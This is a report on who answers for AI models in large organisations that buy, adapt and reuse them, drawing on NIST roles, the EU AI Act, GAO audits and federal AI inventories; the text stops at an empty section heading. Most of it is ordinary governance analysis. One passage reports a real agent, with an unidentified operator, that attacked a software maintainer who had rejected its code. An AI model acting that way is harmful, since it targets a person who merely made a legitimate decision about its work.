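# Who answers for an AI model when many parts of a large organisation build, buy and adapt it

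## What does it mean to own a model, and to answer for what it does?

In governance, the owner of an AI model is the person or office accountable for how an organisation uses the model and how well it performs. A small company that trains one model and sells one product can usually name that person immediately. Government departments and large banks have more trouble because they buy models from outside, several of their offices adapt the models and connect them to office records, and staff use them for tasks the supplier never had in mind. When such a model makes a damaging mistake, many people have contributed to it, and most of them can blame someone else.

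### Models, systems and uses

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a letter into the name of the team that should read it. Its provider and version identify it. An AI system is the model together with the software, instructions, data and people around it, and a use case is one purpose an office uses AI for. People often confuse the three, which causes problems because one model can be part of twenty systems, and a single system such as a chat assistant can serve hundreds of purposes that nobody has written down.

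OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others supply foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other people use to build many different systems. An office can fine-tune a foundation model to do one narrow job better by training it further on a smaller set of examples of that job. The office then has a new version that behaves differently, although almost everything in it came from the original.

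Drift is a change in a system's performance or behaviour after approval, whether the model, its inputs or the world has changed. Repurposing is the use of a model for a task or population for which nobody approved it, and it can happen without anyone changing the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) comes from CERRE, a European policy research centre, and belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It describes a retailer that buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later feeds in performance reviews and attendance records and uses the same system to judge existing employees for promotion. In a milder variant, the department only changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen. Different people now get interviews, although the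 code and training data stay the same.

### Five bureaus and one foundation model

A fictional department that pays benefits shows how these pieces combine. Its five bureaus all rely on the same foundation model from an outside company.

| Bureau | What it uses the model for | How the model got there |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sorting benefit letters and sending each to the right team | A licensed the foundation model and fine-tuned it on old letters |
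| B | Flagging possible fraud | B took A's fine-tuned version |
| C | Managing cases | C bought case software with the foundation model inside |
| D | Whatever staff ask of it | D's staff reach it through a department-wide chat service |
| E | Chasing missing documents | An employee built an automated agent on it, then left |

An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own. Bureau E's agent sends reminders to claimants and closes their cases if they don't reply.

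### What "owner" can hide

At least six parties have a claim to own the letter sorter in Bureau A. The provider trained the foundation model and holds the property rights in it, but has never seen the letters. Bureau A's data team fine-tuned the model and knows which old letters it used to do so. A contractor built the result into the mailroom software. A senior official authorised the system to run. The intake staff use its output every day, so they are the most likely to notice a letter in the wrong pile. A budget holder can end the system's use by declining to renew the licence. Usually, no single party can both explain a mistake and fix it.

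US government role descriptions divide the work even more finely. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), from the institute that writes technical standards for federal agencies, lists nearly twenty roles in the Risk Management Framework, a procedure for managing the security and privacy of information systems. Three have "owner" in the title. A mission or business owner defines the functions the system should support, an information owner sets controls over particular data, and a system owner is responsible for the system itself. An authorizing official accepts the risk of running it, and a chief acquisition officer oversees the buying. The system owner is closest to what people usually mean by an owner. According to NIST's *RMF Resources for New System Owners* (2026), that person is typically responsible for everything from procurement and modification to disposal, including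 who gets access.

The framework deals with security and privacy, though, so a system could satisfy every control in it and keep sending letters to the wrong team. It also assigns owners to systems, so all five bureaus could have conscientious system owners while nobody in the department owned the foundation model that the five systems share.

Under the EU's AI Act, the role of provider of a high-risk system can pass from one organisation to another. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, which gives the rule as amended to July 2026, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must still supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical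 access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. CERRE puts compliance with the high-risk rules at late 2027 or 2028.

It is much harder to become the provider of a *model*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on Bureau A's old letters would take far less than that. If Bureau A were in Europe, it could therefore be the provider of its letter-sorting system without being the provider of the model inside it.

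### What it means to answer

Holding one of these roles does not by itself make someone accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a resignation or bad publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is just supplying information. The forum need not impose any, and may approve of the actor's conduct.

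This definition is narrower than ordinary usage, which makes it more useful. Transparency alone does not meet it, because a department that publishes a list of its models gives a forum information to use, but nobody has yet had to explain anything. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders, budgets and rules set in advance. The official who can switch off Bureau A's sorter controls it, but she is accountable for it only if somebody can call her in and ask why she left it on.

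Causing an outcome is different from answering for it. A clerk who mislabelled a batch of old letters may have caused the sorter to misroute a widow's claim, yet the widow would expect an explanation from the head of the bureau, who had no part in the labelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three widely shared conditions for moral blame: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The clerk meets the first condition but may well not have known the possible consequences.

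Legal liability is mostly about who pays. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer for a harm, from liable parties, who compensate its victims. Under strict liability a party pays without any proof of fault, so it can compensate victims without answering for the harm. The contractor's insurer could settle with the widow without anyone finding out why her letter went astray.

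### Many hands, and three other barriers

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual responses rest on hierarchical or collective responsibility, and Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by what that official caused and could have done differently, and to examine officials' excuses closely.

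In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues against the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in organisations, where one employee can replace another, but if it excused one person it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. He also gives little weight to pleas of ignorance. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. This applies well to AI. The head of a bureau that uses an AI letter sorter cannot know which letter it will misroute, but she ought to know that it will misroute some. Thompson concedes that the method has limits, because after a big oil spill or a financial crisis, the total blame assigned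 to individuals still seems small compared with the damage.

Computing's own standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later applied all four to machine learning.

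The problem of many hands is worse with AI models because developers now reuse whole models as well as code. One group frames the task and picks the data, another trains the model, and others choose between versions, deploy the chosen one and monitor it. Any component that somebody else trained adds its own contributors. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, searched public documents for their business relationships, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The same organisation can be upstream in one relationship, as the supplier, and downstream in another. Bureau A, for example, is downstream of the provider and upstream of Bureau B.

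People excuse software errors by calling them "bugs" and treating them as unavoidable. In 1996 that may have been a mere evasion. With machine learning it is partly true, since even a well-made statistical model gets some cases wrong, so the excuse is harder to reject. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that they expected some misses. If its accuracy later falls, they can blame a bug and avoid admitting negligence.

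The same example also lets people blame the computer. As long as the detector stays within its promised error rate, the remaining 6% starts to look like a property of the machine, although people decided that 6% was acceptable. A determined defender can alternate between the two excuses.

The commercial barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Companies assert strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for the results in their terms of service, and some suppliers refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Manufacturers can also make the user a scapegoat, which Cooper and colleagues say has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

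### Who would answer in each bureau?

When many people contributed to an outcome, a body deciding whom to hold to account has four choices, according to Bovens. It can choose the organisation itself, the person at the top, any one member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts often hold the organisation to account. Inside a public body, accountability officially follows the chain of command.

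That route works tolerably for Bureau A. A adapted the model for a particular job and uses it for that job, so the head of A answers for the widow's letter. But the head may struggle to explain what went wrong. If the fault lies in the foundation model, A needs the provider's help to find it, and the licence may not require the provider to help.

Suppose Bureau B's tool flags an honest claimant and the payments stop. B can object that A made the model, and A can reply that it only made a letter sorter. Cooper and colleagues note that in such disputes it is hard to separate a maker's duty to state a component's limits from a user's duty to check that the component suits the job. B has the weaker case because it alone chose the new purpose, but A still bears some responsibility, particularly if it knew about the reuse and said nothing. A could also break B's tool by improving its own. CERRE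 describes a hospital where one vendor recalibrates a surgical risk score, making it more accurate for elderly patients but pushing two other vendors' systems outside the range of inputs they were validated for.

When Bureau C's vendor swaps the foundation model for a newer version, the software starts leaving dates out of case summaries, and C may not know that the model has changed. Only the vendor can explain the error, but an ombudsman or a court will probably go to the department first. CERRE treats such a swap as a grey area in EU law, where much depends on whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment. In practice, C's position depends on its contract, particularly on whether it requires the vendor to give notice of a new model and help investigate errors.

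In Bureau D, a caseworker pastes an appeal file into the chat assistant. The summary omits a medical report, and the caseworker refuses the appeal. The caseworker signed the refusal and will probably take the blame. That seems only partly fair if the department gave everyone the tool and never said whether it was suitable for appeals. CERRE discusses a close parallel, in which personnel staff rank job candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise and compare their CVs. It considers it unclear whether this makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold for provider status would cover a great many employers.

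Bureau E has the hardest case. Its agent closes the file of a claimant who was in hospital and could not reply, and nobody in the bureau knows why the agent waits fourteen days rather than forty. This is an orphaned model, meaning one still in use for which no current person or office is responsible. A forum can summon the head of E, question her and even dismiss her, but she has no explanation to give. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements make accountability impossible. It examines a real agent, built on the open-source software OpenClaw, that attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator remained unidentifiable.

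Bureau E is better placed than that, since it has a head and presumably a record of who the builder was. Thompson expects designers to have left by the time anyone looks for them, so he wants organisations to name independent, well-informed overseers in advance to find structural faults and get them corrected. If the overseers neglect this job, a forum knows whom to call to account. He admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

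## How does a model come to have several owners, or none?

Bureau E's agent lost its only owner when one employee left. Real departments lose owners in equally ordinary ways, but control of many of their models is split from the first day among the vendor, the buying office and the staff who use the model. Who controls which part depends largely on how the department got the model.

The fullest public evidence on this is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions, and 44 related contracts and agreements, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so the sample shows how different ways of buying affect an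 agency's control, but not how common each one is.

### What the contract lets the buyer do

In principle, an agency has the most control if it writes its own requirements and awards a new contract. The Department of Veterans Affairs did this for a tool to spot signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, but its leaders told GAO that such contracts can take two years to award. The buyer also has to know what to ask for. The Department of Defense wanted Maven, which picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess, quickly enough that it funded the work without well-defined requirements. Officials later found that they couldn't hold the vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts.

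Ordering from an existing contract is faster than setting up a new one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get a tool that helped draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will limit the damage from future disasters. FEMA couldn't have met its deadlines with a new contract, but the existing one restricted the AI terms it could add, and officials told GAO they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. If the tool had produced a bad plan, FEMA would have had to answer for it but could not have made the vendor test for the fault.

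A second FEMA tool assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA had failed to obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the results with other federal agencies or the states. Its staff also noticed that the model struggled to tell one type of dwelling from another, and they told the vendor but kept no record of doing so. Colleagues using the same contract after another disaster might have had to rediscover the weakness. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026.

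Organisations sometimes acquire AI models without asking for them, or even knowing about them. GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a chatbot that met no stated requirement. GAO warns that an agency that accepts AI with no AI terms in the contract runs a higher risk of unexpected costs and of drift. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports that IRS officials did not know that ID.me, the company they paid to verify taxpayers' identities, was using AI to do it, so nobody at the IRS could have taken ownership of that model. This mistake is easy to make because government contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants and may never mention the technology.

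GSA also negotiates for other agencies, and in August 2025 it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for use across the government. GSA then holds the agreement with the provider, while other agencies decide what to use the models for and see the mistakes. This division can help, because GSA tests leading models for USAi, its shared chat platform, and has written contract language that limits vendors' access to users' conversations, which a small agency might struggle to get on its own. But Bureau A can't learn from a general test whether a model sorts benefit letters well.

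Other agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed "other transaction agreements" with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Such agreements appeal to companies that worry about their intellectual property or don't want to set up special accounting for the government. Ordinary contracts come with default clauses, including some that give the government more insight into the contractor's costs. In these agreements officials must choose which protections to include, and nobody may notice a missing clause until they need it.

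Most of the contracts GAO reviewed were for a service rather than a product, so the vendor keeps running the model and the agency receives its output. GAO thinks this is often the better choice because AI needs continual assessment, but the agency has nothing to run if the vendor stops providing the service.

### Models that staff build themselves

Building a model in-house doesn't always make its ownership clear. At the IRS, the research and analytics unit and the IT department often build tools for other units, so one group understands the model and another runs the work it supports. One model was built to select tax returns for research audits, but GAO found that two other units now use it to choose returns for audits aimed at likely noncompliance. The IRS recorded all three uses in a single inventory entry. When GAO said they should be separate, the IRS disagreed, saying that all three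 had a similar goal.

GAO has the better argument. The units deal with different groups of taxpayers, so the model could work well for one group and badly for another. A single entry makes it hard to say who would be responsible for that.

Individual employees now build AI tools too. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), Department of Defense staff used a Google tool to create more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, and had run about 1.1 million sessions with them by mid-April. That is an average of roughly eleven sessions per agent, but an unknown number may have been tried once and abandoned. By June, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) counted hundreds of thousands of agents.

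Each of these agents starts with an obvious owner, the person who made it, but that person may leave. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) mentioned the 100,000 agents alongside a resignation programme through which the department had lost "some really, really good people". He was presenting AI as a way to cope with fewer staff, but departures like those also left Bureau E with an agent nobody could explain.

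An employee can also ignore the official tools and paste work into a public chatbot through a personal account. The organisation then has no contract with the provider for that use, no record of it and no way to switch it off, but the organisation must still answer for any decision that results.

### Undeclared consumers

Even a model with one clear owner can have users the owner does not know about. An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output as input without the knowledge of the model's maintainers. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, explains how this happens. A team writes its model's predictions to a file or log that other people can read. A second team, working against a deadline, finds the predictions useful and connects its own system to them, with no obligation to tell anyone. From then on,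 any change to the model can change how the second team's system behaves.

As with the hospital's recalibrated risk score, the change may be an improvement and still do damage. Suppose Bureau A's letter sorter also estimates the probability that each letter is urgent, and its estimates run 20 points too low. Another team reads these scores from a shared log. It has learned from experience that a score of 60 means 80, so it gives same-day handling to every letter scoring 60 or more. When Bureau A corrects the scores, letters with a true 60% chance of being urgent also reach the threshold. The other team suddenly has more letters to handle the same day, and Bureau A doesn't know that its correction caused the problem.

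The head of Bureau A can't answer for a use she doesn't know about, and the other team depends on a model it doesn't control. The model also becomes harder to retire, because its owner can't tell which teams would lose its output. Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions or strict service agreements, so that teams have to identify themselves before they can read the output. A team that relies on someone else's output can also freeze a copy of it and adopt updates only after checking them, but this means working with stale data and maintaining several versions.

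Their paper draws on engineering experience and gives no count of undeclared consumers. An audit of Advana, the Department of Defense's data platform, offers a partial parallel. The department's inspector general (2026) found that the CDAO had connected 78 of 387 source systems, about a fifth, to Advana without first making a data sharing agreement. The CDAO knew about those connections, so they weren't undeclared, but the data began to flow without agreed terms.

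Agents increase the risk because, as *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) points out, their outputs can call other software and trigger actions outside the system. An undeclared consumer of Bureau A's scores might once have been a chart that looked odd when the scores changed, but it could now be an agent that closes cases.

### How a model loses its owner

Public records contain many examples of lost owners and of discontinued systems, but very few confirmed cases of a system that outlived its owner.

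The IRS is the best-documented example of staff leaving. Between January and May 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The team overseeing AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and suspended its quality reviews of the AI inventory. IRS officials told GAO that because people had left at such short notice, their remaining colleagues could find it hard to tell whether a project was active, paused or cancelled. The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff. When the Treasury demanded justifications for individual contracts, some questions were hard to answer because the people who knew the technical details had left.

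Losses like these can gradually leave a model without an owner. The builder leaves first, and no one who remains knows the reasons for the model's settings. Her manager still officially owns the model but can't explain it. When the manager moves on too, the successor inherits a list of duties that may not mention the model, and the reviewer who might have noticed the gap has also left.

Some AI use cases at the IRS may have lost their owner in 2025. The chief technology officer's AI group supported 11 use cases in January. By May, half of the group's staff had left, the IRS had not renewed two staffing contracts, and the group had paused or suspended its support for 10 of the 11. It is unclear from GAO's account whether any of the 10 kept running without support. Any that did had no owner unless a business unit had taken charge of it.

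A reorganisation need not leave a model without an owner if someone records the handover. GAMECHANGER, an AI search tool for defence policy documents, has an unusually clear history. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) developed it and transferred ownership to the department's Comptroller on 1 February 2022. The tool ran on Advana, whose management moved to the new CDAO that same year, according to DefenseScoop (2025). In June 2026 the CDAO announced that it was moving the search functions to GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, and gave the date on which support for the old application would end. But by JAIC's account, GAMECHANGER was already the department's most used AI tool in 2022, and a tool with a dozen users would be much less likely to get an announcement.

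The Small Business Administration left a vaguer record. FedScoop reported that, during a period when its chief information officer changed several times, the agency told GAO that each of the 21 AI uses on its internal list was decommissioned, never deployed or paused as of March 2025. Somebody still has to decide whether to restart a paused tool, whereas a decommissioned one should need no further decisions.

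A good owner can lose a model when a contract ends. The IRS cancelled the contract for one of its translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for that use case. In the Air Force, NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that more than 700,000 people had used, was due to close when its contract ended on 31 December 2025. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users had about three weeks to move their work and no export tool. This treated users poorly, but a chatbot that has closed no longer needs an owner. A model is more likely to be left without an owner when the agency keeps a copy that works without the vendor, such as a fine-tuned model on its own servers, after the contract that paid for the people who maintained it has ended.

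A pilot can outlast its owner. It usually belongs to a project team with an end date, and staff who find the tool useful may keep using it after the team disbands. Sculley and colleagues warn that time pressure tempts organisations to use a prototype as the finished system. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in it.

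Official records can lag behind a tool's move from trial to routine use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) first listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed. It later changed the entry to deployed and gave June 2025 as the start date, about a year before the public inventory showed the tool in use, according to FedScoop. ICE may have had a clear owner for the tool throughout, but anyone relying on the inventory would have thought there was not yet a tool in use that needed one.

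When an organisation discontinues a platform, every model built on it needs another platform and possibly a new owner. The Joint Common Foundation was JAIC's shared platform for developing AI. Several development efforts were already using it when it reached its first operational stage, according to Defense Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center’s Common Development Platform Reaches IOC*. In March 2022 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended a plan for developing the platform and bringing users onto it. Officials told GAO in January 2023 that they had finished merging the platform's key areas into Advana, and in September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that the department had discontinued support for the Foundation. Defense One (2025) reported that the CDAO had put Advana's own development on hold in June 2024 and decided to split it in two.

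None of this shows that the closure left any models without an owner. The CDAO told GAO that individual users and programmes had adopted alternatives, and they may have moved everything worth keeping and shut down the rest. To confirm that, an auditor would need a list of the platform's models with a destination or retirement date for each, and GAO's public follow-up doesn't include one. GAO closed its recommendation because the department had replaced the platform's functions, which doesn't show what happened to any particular model.

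A provider can also retire the version of a model that an office relies on, usually on a date the provider chooses. Someone then has to test the office's prompts, thresholds and fine-tuning on a newer version. If the person who set them up has left, the office may switch without testing, leaving many people using a version that nobody has checked is suitable for the job.

### How common are orphaned models?

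No public audit or inspector general's report from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted the models or agents left without an owner. GAO came closest at the IRS, concluding that the departures and contract changes would affect the status of "an unknown number" of use cases.

At the Department of Agriculture, auditors found that 73 of 82 AI use cases lacked an authorisation to operate and were missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system, according to ExecutiveGov. The department's inspector general, USDA OIG (2026), recommended a process to continually review and update its AI inventory. This is a serious failure of oversight, but the figure doesn't show how many tools had no owner, because a tool can lack authorisation and still have an attentive owner.

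The only figures that seem to answer this question come from surveys, several of them by or for companies that sell software for managing AI. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 418 respondents were IT and security professionals who answered online, and nothing indicates that they were a random sample.

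In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance also overstated the main result by claiming that 82% of organisations "have unknown AI agents" running, since agents discovered last year are no longer unknown. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that many security staff have found agents they didn't know about and few are sure that their clean-up is thorough. It can't show how many agents lack an owner, because an agent the security team didn't know about may have a conscientious owner in the finance department.

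Other surveys measure conditions that would make orphaning easier. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which 43% of organisations ran agents through shared or generic accounts and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. Both practices make an abandoned agent harder to spot, because its actions appear under a colleague's name or under no particular person's. *Bridging the AI Model Governance Gap*, an April 2025 survey of 309 practitioners by the software vendor Anaconda, found that nearly one in five organisations had no formal documentation of their models' dependencies or origins. These answers are also self-reported.

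FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies had marked roughly 9% of the AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory as retired. Agencies may have retired some of these before 2025, and the inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community.

The 9% doesn't measure how many models were abandoned, because an agency can record a retirement only if somebody knows that the tool exists, decides to end its use and tells whoever keeps the inventory. An orphaned model has nobody to do this, so it is more likely to be listed as active or never to have been listed. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired its suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because officials decided that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. GAO criticised them for not writing down what they had learned, but they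 did make the decision that an owner is supposed to make.

An agent that has been retired on paper can keep its passwords and permissions until someone removes them. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether an agency has retired a tool, renamed it or lost track of it when its entry disappears from the agency's inventory. According to FedScoop, not every agency maintains the identifiers that would let people track a use case from one year to the next, and the Department of Homeland Security has removed some entries from its inventory.

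## What do AI inventories record, and what do they miss?

Organisations keep model inventories, which list their models or use cases with facts about each, so that a department can look up a tool it has lost track of. The US federal government publishes an inventory covering most civilian agencies, but it lists what they use AI for and has no column for the model.

### The rules and the form

President Trump's Executive Order 13960 set the basic inventory requirement in December 2020, and Congress put it into law in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, according to a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issued the current rules in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Trump had by then revoked his predecessor's main order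 on AI, but OMB kept the inventories, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes.

US federal agencies file an inventory of their AI uses once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires them to include AI that comes inside other software and AI that someone else bought or built for them. If in doubt, they should list the use. The form has 23 general fields, though not every use case needs all of them. Nine more cover safeguards for high-impact AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

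| Subject | What the agency enters |
|---|---|
| Identity | ID, name, agency, bureau, contact email |
| Status | Stage of development, start date, whether to withhold the entry from the public |
| Purpose | Topic area, problem to solve, expected benefits, outputs |
| Technology | Type of AI; whether the agency bought it, contracted for it or built it, with any vendor's name; whether it has an authorisation to operate, with the system's name; any custom code; a link to open-source code |
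| Data | Data for training, fine-tuning or evaluation; a link to any public dataset; use of personal information; a link to the privacy assessment; demographic variables in the model |
| Risk | Whether the use is high-impact |
| Safeguards (fully deployed high-impact uses only) | Testing before deployment, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, consultation |

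None of these fields records the official responsible for the use case, or the name or version of the model. The contact email comes closest to identifying a responsible person, but agencies may replace it with a general enquiries address in the version they publish. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register that draws on OMB's data file, left out the email column because most of the addresses belonged to named federal scientists. Anyone with a question could write to these scientists, but they may have no authority over the tool.

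The vendor field may contain the name of the model's provider, or of a contractor that built something on another company's model. The authorisation field is more helpful than it looks, because an investigator can use the name of an authorised system to find its system owner, although the owner may not know which foundation model the system uses.

### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies reported 3,611 use cases for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list, with 447 entries, but classed only two as high-impact.

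Many of these 3,611 uses were not in operation. AI Analytics counts 1,479 in development or acquisition, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 entries in none of these stages. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses as "deployed or piloted", compared with 1,480 in AI Analytics' figures. The higher number equals the total minus the retired entries and those in development or acquisition, so it appears to include all 338 unclassified entries.

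Press accounts also disagree about growth. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase over 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop put it at nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec used 1,757, which is probably an early, incomplete count, because OMB was still adding submissions after the December deadline. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* gives a total of 2,133 as of 23 January 2025. The better figure is 69%, the increase from 2,133 to the 2025 total of 3,611.

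GovExec and Global Government Forum also report 56 agencies, while FedScoop reports "roughly 40". OMB's file contains use cases from 41. The other 15 may have filed only a notice that they use no AI, or only a list of ordinary commercial products, since OMB's rules allow both, but the published data don't confirm this.

Even 69% probably overstates how much AI use grew. NASA's inventory went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. The agency had started reporting research and development uses that it previously left out. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the increase to 51%, and some of that will also come from better record-keeping.

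The totals also depend on what staff count as a use case. Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI use cases, while others had not. Two offices in the Department of Justice each listed what appears to be the same use of PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. One office called it high-impact and the other did not, although the tool has helped determine who is eligible for early release. A reader could easily count PATTERN twice, or see only the entry that does not call it high-impact.

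### How many safeguard fields are blank?

In AI Analytics' count, 318 of the 445 high-impact entries (71%) have no answer on whether anyone tested the AI before deployment. Each of the other seven safeguard questions it tracks has 317 or 318 blanks. These counts are nearly identical, so agencies probably skipped the whole block rather than particular questions. Agencies report an established process for appealing against the AI's output in only 16 entries. They mark appeals as not applicable in another 34, in some cases because the law rules them out.

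Some of the blanks are legitimate, because OMB requires the answers only for high-impact uses in full deployment, and the 445 can include pilots, retired tools and tools still in development. AI Analytics is therefore a little unfair to present them as silence about legal obligations. A Brookings finding is more worrying because it covers only high-impact uses that were already deployed. More than 85% of these lacked some of the required information, counting a safeguard still "in process" as missing.

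A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody did the work. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the VA described its precautions in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She thought the VA might still be taking the same care without publishing the details, but said the omission gave her much less confidence. Agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, 11 days before OMB published the combined inventory.

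### What auditors found

The broadest audit is GAO's December 2023 review, which covered the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Its auditors compared the entries with the requirements in federal guidance and interviewed officials. Three agencies reported no AI uses. Of the other 20, five gave comprehensive information for every use case, and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required facts, such as a use's stage of development, and two listed things they later decided were not AI.

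This method is good at finding faulty entries but much less likely to find a tool that nobody entered, so the figure of 15 out of 20 may make the agencies' inventories look better than they are.

GAO found a similar mistake when it examined cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department's inventory listed two AI use cases for cybersecurity, but officials conceded that one of them was not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* identifies it as an automated scoring and feedback tool. DHS reviewed the inventory, but it acknowledged to GAO that nobody checked whether the systems its components listed as AI were in fact AI. Listing one ordinary program by mistake does little harm, but the lack of a check is more serious because DHS may also accept its components' judgement when they leave out a system as not AI.

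GAO has since closed its recommendation that DHS verify its inventory entries, judging that the department had implemented it. In February 2026 GAO found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Harris told Congress that the VA had still not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendation on its inventory by September 2025. GAO's public notes on most of the other agencies date from 2024, when it had closed four of the review's 35 recommendations and none of the 15 about AI inventories.

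FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reported that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory until March 2026, two months after that year's deadline, although it had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. GAO recommended that the agency write procedures for reporting AI, and the agency agreed.

In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general found that the new inventory omitted a pilot the agency was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans, although OMB's rules cover pilots, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to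 collect every AI use case in the agency, but the inspector general will not close them until it sees evidence that the agency has acted.

### What agencies may leave out

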